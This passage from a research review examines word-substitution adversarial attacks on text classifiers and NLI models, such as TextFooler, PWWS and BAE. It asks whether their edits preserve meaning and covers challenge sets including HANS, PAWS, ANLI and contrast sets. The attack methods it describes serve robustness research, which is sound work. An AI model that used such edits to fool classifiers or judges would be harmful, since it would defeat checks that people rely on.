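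They then tightened the limits in the version of TextFooler they had tested. They raised the minimum similarity between word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9 and between sentence vectors to 0.98, and added LanguageTool as a filter. Readers' ratings rose to about 4 and judges' accuracy at spotting edits fell to 58.8%, but the attack stopped working on most texts.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
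|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-vector limit caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it while keeping the other two limits brought success on IMDB back up to 87.1%. Differences in limits also explain why TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic search. Under identical limits on the film-review sentences, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the tight ones), although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

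Strict limits also block good replacements, so the figures don't show that about nine in ten of the original successes were invalid. They are even weaker evidence for NLI, because nobody rated the SNLI and MNLI edits and the limits came from ratings of other texts.

### Are the replacements synonyms?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues had crowdworkers judge single word replacements instead of whole texts. The replacements came from four attacks on BERT models that classified news by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment: TextFooler; BERT-Attack; BAE, which resembles BERT-Attack but requires a much higher sentence similarity; and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. For each attack, crowdworkers saw 100 replacements with a few words of context and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the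 change preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If *q* is the share of valid replacements and *p*(*i*) the share of successful attacks that replace *i* words, then

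P(valid) ≈ Σ *p*(*i*) · *q*ⁱ

With *q* = 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack about 6% and a three-word attack 1.4%. Averaging these chances over the actual attacks gives about 4% valid for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, 24% of the texts would get only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, so 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues believe the estimate is too high, because a reader who accepts each change separately may not accept them all together. They didn't collect ratings of complete attacks, so we don't know whether the estimate is too low or too high.

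Another result from Hauser and colleagues does not depend on that assumption. When they kept TextFooler's limits but compared each altered version with the original text instead of the previous version, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on the news data and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad replacements to synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense. "Recommend" has "commend" under one sense and "urge" under another, and only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it". PWWS takes synonyms from any sense. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a news classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in some other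 sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word. In one headline, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". Some of the 75.4% may still preserve the meaning, because the program sometimes misidentifies senses and WordNet's senses can be very similar.

Attacks that don't use a dictionary choose from worse candidate substitutes. Chiang and Lee found that among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in TextFooler's vector space, an average of only 0.22 were WordNet synonyms for the right sense of the word, while 1.01 were synonyms for a wrong sense.

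The automatic checks miss many changes in meaning and grammar. A sentence encoder gives nearly the same similarity score whether the new words are synonyms or antonyms, because the two sentences still share most of their words. Even putting in up to ten random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee also tested the grammar checker LanguageTool on 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors. They gave an average of 4.37 verbs in each sentence a wrong form, but it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. These failures also weaken the tightened version of TextFooler. Chiang and Lee often found ungrammatical verb forms in its output, and such forms score high on similarity and get past the grammar checker.

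### The same meaning or the same answer?

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 crowdworkers try to fool a RoBERTa model on 170 film reviews by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers could see which words mattered most to the model and how its confidence changed after each replacement. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler and 38.2% for a faster variant of the genetic search.

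A second group of crowdworkers rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the successful human edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's and 82% to 86% of those by the three other algorithms. These shares somewhat overstate how often sentiment was preserved, because they leave out texts whose average rating fell exactly on the midpoint. The successful human edits also read no more naturally than the machine-made ones. People needed about 11 attempts per success, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

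The 93% and the 4% reported by Hauser and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measured different things. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning. Readers still gave the edited review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. RoBERTa's switch to "positive" was therefore a mistake, even though the edit had not preserved the phrase's meaning. For long reviews, the sentiment ratings of Mozes and colleagues are the better guide to whether the correct answer stays the same. The correct answer is much easier to change in an eight-word NLI hypothesis, where a single bad replacement can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

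### Attacks that pass a human filter

One reply to these criticisms is to discard the bad attacks and see whether the good ones still work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests that includes MNLI. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only the edits that fooled all three. For word-level attacks, they also dropped any edit that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in if at least four chose the original label.

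Filtering removed about 90% of the attacks, and 97.6% of TextFooler's on MNLI. Automatic filters rejected 60% to 80% of the edits before annotators saw any. Of the edits that reached annotators, 30% to 40% were dropped because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a new label, so human review removed between 50% and 70%. This breakdown is milder than the paper's abstract, which attributes the whole loss to changed meanings and misled annotators.

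Models still did badly on the examples that remained after filtering. The averages below cover all five tasks. They include distracting additions and human-written items that did not go through the filter, so the last column gives accuracy on TextFooler's edits alone.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | TextFooler's edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 33.7% | 42.0% |
| RoBERTa | 91.4% | 50.2% | 56.5% |
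| DeBERTa, a later encoder | 92.7% | 60.9% | 65.1% |

So valid attacks exist, and they also fool models they weren't aimed at. The filtered items don't show how common such attacks are, because each item had to fool three models to be included. Wang and colleagues also report how often an attack on a correctly classified text produced an edit that passed every filter. TextFooler's rate was 9.0% on film-review sentences and 1.6% on MNLI, and no attack reached 11% on any task. Their figures for human accuracy, 85% to 92% depending on the task, are less informative than they seem because they compare one annotator with the majority on items where at least four of the five annotators agreed, which almost guarantees a score of 80% or more.

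Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, reran 576 of the items on newer models. The models listed as "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3" were smaller versions, tested in November and December 2025. *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier account of the same testing platform, explains that the model gets the task as a prompt and that its answer counts as correct if the label in it matches the official one. RTE is a second NLI test, and SST-2 consists of film-review sentences.

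| Model | MNLI | RTE | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 86.8% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.6% | 90.1% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 88.9% | 67.6% |

These scores are hard to interpret because Deniz and colleagues report no results for the unedited items, and even call Adversarial GLUE the "clean" condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly half of the MNLI items wrong, but some of those errors may be ordinary disagreements with crowdworkers over what counts as neutral. The model did far better on RTE, where it only had to decide whether the hypothesis follows.

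Their second test, AdvGLUE++, contains 38,054 items. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) lists TextFooler and TextBugger, which makes typos, among the attacks used to produce them. On the MNLI part, GPT-5 mini scored 47.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.6%, below the roughly one third expected from guessing. Either the edits push the model towards particular wrong labels, or many of the official labels no longer fit the edited sentences. People would have to relabel a sample to find out which.

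### Language models as judges

Human checks are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to check whether two texts mean the same, as Yu and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3. In principle, the model can detect an antonym that a sentence encoder misses.

There is little evidence on how accurately DeepSeek-V3 judges whether paraphrases preserve meaning. Human annotators accepted nearly the same share of paraphrases as the model, which is reassuring, but two judges can accept equal shares and still disagree about which paraphrases are good, so the gap between the shares isn't an error rate. Measuring the error requires human and model verdicts on the same sentence pairs, which show how often the model accepts a bad paraphrase and how often it rejects a good one.

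A judge that accepts some bad edits can be adequate for a careful paraphraser but useless for a crude word-swapping attack, because the damage depends on how many bad edits the attack produces. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good edits and 10% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 successful attacks are good, it passes 450 good edits and 50 bad ones. If only 100 are good, it passes 90 of each, so half of the attacks counted as valid are invalid.

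A second judge may not help much. Deniz and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between two judges on overall scores (for models' answers, not edits), but two language models can make the same mistake. The risk is greater when the judge is also a target, as DeepSeek-V3 was for Yu and colleagues, because a construction that leads it to answer a question wrongly may also lead it to misjudge a comparison of two questions. Their training also rewarded any paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted, although the annotators accepted paraphrases at a similar rate, which suggests that this had a limited effect.

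### What a valid attack proves

If two texts have the same correct answer and a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. A valid attack therefore proves that the model is inconsistent on that input, but it doesn't show how often the model errs on text that wasn't produced by an adversarial search, or which feature of the edit changed the answer.

Word counts by Hauser and colleagues illustrate the second problem. The words that TextFooler removed from news items had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, and the words it inserted had a median of 18. Of the removed words, 67% had their highest relative frequency in the correct news category, compared with 25% of the inserted words, about what chance would give with four categories. For the words PWWS inserted, the share was only 16%. A model that relied on lexical cues would be vulnerable to such edits,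 because they remove words associated with the right answer and sometimes add words associated with a wrong one. But a model that didn't use these cues would also be vulnerable if it had learned the rare words poorly. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to choose edits by the suspected cue rather than by whether they make the model fail, and use equally rare words on both sides of the comparison.

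## What did purpose-built test sets show about fine-tuned models?

Starting in 2018, several groups chose test items to target a specific cue they suspected models relied on, instead of searching for any edit that made a model fail. The simplest of these tests only hid the premise from the model, so it needed no new sentences.

### Answering without the premise

Nobody can tell whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a sentence they haven't seen, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained on hypotheses alone using fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent pairs of words. At about the same time, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*,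 Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with InferSent's sentence encoder, which takes word order into account.

| Test data | Majority baseline | fastText | InferSent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The InferSent encoder gained only two or three points from word order, so most of the clues must be in the choice of words. Scores also barely fell on the mismatched genres, which supports the suspicion that the clues come from how crowdworkers write hypotheses, whatever the topic.

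To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) · *p*(label)) ]

The value is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. In SNLI, "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were associated with entailment, "tall" and "sad" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. Most of these associations are easy to explain. Photo captions usually describe an activity, and "sleeping" contradicts nearly all such captions. Many of the photos show dogs, so workers who needed a false caption wrote about cats. The example in the instructions, "There are animals outdoors", may also have contributed to the associations for "animal" and "outdoors".

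Poliak and colleagues instead calculated how often each word appeared with each label. In the SNLI sentences they counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 91% of the 43 occurrences of "asleep". But each such word covers few examples. The five strongest signs of contradiction in MNLI each appeared in 0.1% to 7.6% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many such clues. Sentence length was another clue in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

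A model can score well without the premise by using world knowledge as well as by exploiting flaws in the data. Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. On one of the six, it correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which takes some knowledge of the world. On another, it seems to have detected bad grammar, which automatic word replacement had introduced into many of the hypotheses that were not entailed.

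These scores show that the data contains clues, but a model that also sees the premise might ignore them. Gururangan and colleagues checked this by dividing each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They tested three pre-BERT NLI models that used both premise and hypothesis. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's matched genres, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

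Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the hard pairs may also contain more wrong labels and more difficult inferences. DIIN clearly used the premise as well, since it got most of the hard pairs right, and those are by definition the ones fastText got wrong. Still, the split shows that DIIN's 86.5% score on the whole SNLI test set doesn't measure how well it compares two sentences.

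Discarding the easy examples would not rid the data of spurious cues. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would become a cue for entailment or neutral instead, because it would remain only in pairs with those labels.

### Changing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested whether models could correctly classify sentence pairs that differ by one word or short phrase. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced the word or phrase to create each hypothesis. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction because SNLI's labels treat both sentences as describing the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 were contradictions.

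Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, and half occur there about 150 times or more. Three crowdworkers checked each pair. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would get 94.1% of the labels right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself, so the new test is easier for people.

Three networks that scored 84.7% to 87.9% on SNLI fell to between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new test set. All three predate BERT and started from fixed lists of word vectors. A fourth network, which could also use WordNet's relations between words, fell less, from 88.6% to 83.5%. A baseline that only looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8% on the new test set.

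The network ESIM did well on words that SNLI uses often. It got 96.1% of the changes of colour right, but 21.0% of the changes of ordinal number (such as "fifth" to "16th") and 3.3% of the changes of planet. Its accuracy also depended on how often the same two words had appeared in contradictions during training:

| Earlier contradictions with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
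| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM had apparently learned which words exclude each other, such as red and blue, one pair at a time. When it hadn't seen a pair, its wrong answer was usually "entailment", the label that word overlap suggests, since every other word in the two sentences matched. Overlap may also explain its 99.7% accuracy on synonyms, where the WordNet baseline scored only 70.5%. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the networks answered "entailment" there because of the matching words, without recognising the synonyms. The test rules out unknown words as the cause of the failures, but the networks may still have lacked facts about how known words relate.

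### HANS

McCoy and colleagues removed the need for such facts. In HANS, their challenge set, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model doesn't have to know any synonyms or opposites. It does have to use the structure of the sentence. HANS targets three rules that a model might have learned in place of the task:

| Rule | Pair for which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
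|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

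Each rule is a special case of the one above it, and training on MNLI encourages all three. The subsequence rule gives the right answer for 1,274 MNLI training pairs and the wrong answer for 72, while the constituent rule is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58. About half of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle those by learning a separate rule about negation while still relying on the overlap rule.

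To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. One template pairs "The *noun₁* *preposition* the *noun₂* *verb*" with the hypothesis "The *noun₂* *verb*", producing "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The sentences are a little stilted, but the templates allow tight control. Any noun in the core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject or object of any suitable verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Pairs for the overlap rule never fit the two narrower rules, and pairs for the subsequence rule never fit the constituent rule.

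The BERT model in the table was trained on MNLI and scored 84% on that dataset. On HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", so its six scores average 55%. A model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Three older networks did worse than BERT on most of the pairs where the rules fail.

BERT's scores on single templates are more revealing than the averages. On passive premises, it labelled every hypothesis as implied, whether or not it was. It also got every simple swap wrong, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge". It did somewhat better when a word in the premise signalled doubt. When the premise began with a word such as "if" or "unless", about half the time BERT correctly labelled the clause after that word as not implied.

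People found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who missed an obvious control question, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), so they were evidently not following the overlap rule.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The 16% and 4% come from a single trained model. To see how much such figures vary, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

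On MNLI, the copies were almost identical, with scores between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two thirds of the test pairs got the right answer from every copy. On HANS, the copies differed widely, above all on pairs for which the lexical overlap rule fails:

| HANS pairs that are not entailed | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
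| – passive premises | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

So two models with the same design, training data and MNLI score can handle "The lawyer called the judge" quite differently. The result also weakens any claim that one model or training method beats another on HANS if the claim is based on a single run of each.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training error is low, with higher error between basins. The copies therefore seem to form distinct groups rather than a smooth scale, and chance early in training may decide which solution a copy ends up with.

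The 100 copies scored about 57% on HANS overall. Models retrained in 2026 give similar results. Ravuru and Srivastava report 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) starts from a BERT that scores 59%. Larger models can also rely on the three rules after this kind of training. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39% and 45% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, where guessing would give 50%.

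### PAWS

Models can also rely on word overlap in other tasks, such as paraphrase identification, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. In a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on this collection therefore does little to teach a model that "flights from New York to Florida" differs in meaning from "flights from Florida to New York".

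*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) generated the missing cases automatically, using an edit that preserves syntax. A program labels each word or phrase in a sentence with its part of speech, or with a type such as "person" or "location". It then fills each position with a word or phrase of the same kind from the same sentence, and a language model picks the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"

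Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also back-translated Wikipedia sentences through German to get reordered versions with the same meaning. People corrected or rejected clumsy swaps, and five raters judged every pair. A pair stayed in the main dataset only if at least four raters agreed.

The table gives accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS, before and after nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs joined the training data.

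| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labels every pair a paraphrase scores about 31%. Before the extra training, BERT scored only slightly higher. After the training, its score on the ordinary Quora test stayed at 90.5%.

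The scores in the middle rows overstate how well those models did. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score about 69%, and only DIIN and BERT beat that after training. BiLSTM, ESIM and Decomposable Attention scored lower, though they did get better at ranking likely paraphrases above unlikely ones. The bag-of-words model, which uses no word order beyond adjacent pairs, learned almost nothing. PAWS can therefore distinguish models that lacked the right training examples from models that can't learn from them.

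### Is it fair to test what training never showed?

BERT's large gain on PAWS raises an objection to all these tests. If 12,000 examples are enough to fix the problem, the model may have failed because its earlier training data lacked the construction being tested, rather than because it had learned a bad rule.

The objection is strong for *Breaking NLI*. ESIM did badly on pairs of words it hadn't seen in contradictions and almost perfectly on those it had seen often. A network that confuses Mars with Venus lacks a fact, whether or not it uses word overlap. Some HANS templates are also unfair in this sense, because sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced" confuse people too.

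Unfamiliar language is a less likely explanation for much of the failure on HANS. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern that HANS requires, and sentences like "The judge called the lawyer" are ordinary. They also cite earlier work showing that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that the pretrained model could tell subjects from objects. The errors also went in one direction. A model that couldn't interpret passives should make mistakes on both entailed and non-entailed pairs, but BERT answered "entailment" to virtually all of them.

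All 100 copies were trained on the same MNLI examples, but the best copy got 66% of the subject-object swaps right and the worst got none. Training on MNLI therefore allowed success on the swaps without ensuring it. The objection is stronger for passives, since no copy got more than 4% of the non-entailed ones right.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, after which it scored about 100% on every part of the challenge set. This confirms that MNLI's shortage of such pairs was a large part of the cause of BERT's low scores on HANS. The shortage explains why BERT adopted a shortcut, but it was still a shortcut. MNLI allowed BERT to use either word overlap or sentence structure, and BERT relied mostly on overlap. The retraining result does rule out the stronger conclusion that BERT is unable to use sentence structure in this task.

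### Contrast sets

Hand-edited versions of ordinary test items avoid part of this problem because they stay close to the kind of text the model trained on. Gardner and colleagues made sets of these edited items, called contrast sets, for ten datasets, covering tasks from classifying film reviews to syntactic parsing. They estimate that one person can produce 1,000 items in about a week.

A model passes the contrast consistency test only if it gives the correct answer for every text in a group of edited versions of the same original. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 41% of groups of four, so low consistency alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

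Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. How strongly this drop suggests that models rely on lexical cues depends on the edits. One question is about the order of two events, and changing "once" to "before" in "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the answer. But in a film review, the edits changed "promising" to "perfect" and "fails miserably" to "creates a deep connection", so a model that only counts positive and negative words could still classify the edited review correctly.

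### Adversarial NLI

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing so that their tests wouldn't focus on one system's weaknesses. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, instead had people write examples to fool a model. A crowdworker saw a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

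The work proceeded in three rounds:

1. The opponent was a large BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the passages came from Wikipedia.
2. The opponent was a group of RoBERTa models, trained on the same data plus a fact-checking dataset called FEVER and the examples from round 1.
3. The RoBERTa models had also trained on round 2, and the passages now included news, fiction, speech and instructions.

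The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, and was 8.6% in round 3, which used more varied passages. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training set of 162,865 examples also includes hypotheses that the model got right.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
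| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, all data including ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

BERT's score of zero in round 1 is expected, because that test set contains only items that had fooled it. The other low scores are more informative. RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%, below the one third that guessing would give, though the adversary models in those rounds were closely related to it.

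Hypothesis-only models scored 43% to 50% on ANLI, well above the one third expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues say that these models do poorly, which is true compared with SNLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored just 29% to 33% on the three rounds, so cues from those datasets did not help. The models that scored higher must have learned new cues from ANLI's own training data. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa gained less than three points from seeing the premise, which suggests that it made little use of the comparison between premise and hypothesis that ANLI is supposed to test.

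The results also support Gardner and colleagues' worry about writing test examples to fool a particular model. RoBERTa is clearly better than BERT on MNLI, but in round 3, where the examples were written to fool RoBERTa, a BERT trained on SNLI, MNLI and all three rounds scored 46.1%, compared with RoBERTa's 44.4%.

ANLI gives less evidence than HANS about which cue a model uses, because its writers could exploit any weakness they found. An expert labelled 500 development items from each round by the kind of inference they required. Of these, 58% needed reasoning or outside facts and 22% depended on relations between words, with some items in several groups. A model can fail many of these items without relying on any lexical cue.

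### Scrambling and deleting words

All the tests so far have a right answer that the model misses. In another kind of test, researchers damage the sentences until people can no longer answer, then check whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the answer probably came from something the damage left intact.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, randomly shuffled the words of NLI pairs and found that leading models mostly kept the labels they had given the intact pairs. This is better evidence than another of their results. For 98.7% of MNLI examples, at least one shuffled version received the label that was correct for the original, but a model picking one of the three labels at random would hit the correct one at least once in ten shuffles 98.3% of the time. Some shuffled pairs also received the correct label when the intact pair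 had not.

The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, yet it scored 72% on MNLI in McCoy and colleagues' tests, compared with 84% for BERT. So a model can label most pairs in this dataset correctly from the words in the two sentences, without using word order.

An ordinary NLI model has to choose one of three labels and can't report that its input is gibberish, so keeping the same answer on scrambled text isn't necessarily a mistake. A person forced to choose might also guess from the words. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) added a fourth label for invalid input and trained BERT to use it on scrambled examples. After training on MNLI, BERT became highly sensitive to word order, including on ANLI, which it had not been trained on. So BERT can detect scrambled text, but ordinary NLI training doesn't require it to.

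Deleting words allows more control than shuffling them. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) measured how corrupted data affects NLI models. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), one experiment in that study trained BERT on meaningless sentences and tested it on meaningful ones, and the other did the reverse. If a model trained on nonsense does well on normal sentences, the nonsense must still contain patterns that predict the labels.

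Removing the nouns from the doctor and lawyer example shows what such patterns could be. The premise becomes "The thanked the after the" and the hypothesis becomes "The thanked the". A reader can no longer tell who thanked whom, but every word of the hypothesis is still in the premise, so the overlap rule still gives "entailment". Negation words would also remain. In their 2026 follow-up, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models answering directly, including fine-tuned encoders, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to defeat models trained on the older cues, they kept only 14% to 29%.

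## When does a correlation in the data become a shortcut in the model?

A large dataset contains many correlations between words and labels, but a model trained on it relies on only some of them. Many correlations come from the writers' habits, such as negating a premise to contradict it, and others are accidental.

### Correlations that arise by chance

In a large vocabulary, some words will match a label by luck. "Definitely" may reveal nothing about whether a review is positive and still turn up mostly in the positive reviews of one dataset, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads eight times out of ten. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimated how many such words to expect. They imagine a dataset of *D* words, split evenly between two classes, and a vocabulary that includes *V* uninformative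 words, each with a frequency of at most *p* in both classes. A word counts as spurious if the logarithm of its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other exceeds a threshold *γ*. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

*V* · (1 − Φ(*γ*/*σ*)), where *σ*² = (1/*D*)(1/*p* − 1)

and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. The number grows with the vocabulary and shrinks as the dataset gets larger. Take a dataset of a million words and 20,000 uninformative words that should each occur about ten times. With *γ* = log 2, the formula gives at least 280 words that are, by luck alone, more than twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The true figure would be closer to 2,700, because the variance in the paper's own proof is four times the value used in the formula.

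An attacker could exploit such a word by replacing "certainly" with "definitely" in a negative review. The attack works only if the model has learned the accidental correlation. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weights each word by its frequency in each class, learns it automatically, but Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that neural networks learn it too.

Their experiments give this assumption only limited support. They attacked four models trained on Yelp reviews by replacing about 10% of the words with near-synonyms, which lowered the accuracy of one neural network from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random replacements had almost no effect. But on reviews altered to fool one model, the others were still 78% to 91% accurate, compared with 88% to 95% on the original reviews. All four had learned from the same reviews, with the same accidental correlations, so if those correlations were the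 main weakness, reviews that fooled one model should have fooled the others more often.

### Should any single word predict the label?

More data weakens accidental correlations but not those that come from habit. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show why in *Competency Problems*, where they argue more broadly that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it might be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single word, so that only combinations of words carry information about the label.

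Their model of habit imagines a writer who draws examples from such a perfectly balanced source but throws some away. If an example contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Among the examples that contain the word, the share of positive ones becomes

*p* = 1/(2 − *r*)

Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative examples with the word. If *r* is 0.2, the writer discards ten of the negative ones, which leaves 50 positive examples out of 90, or 56%. Collecting more data from the same writer keeps the share at 56% and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if they have different habits, but not if the instructions give them all the same idea.

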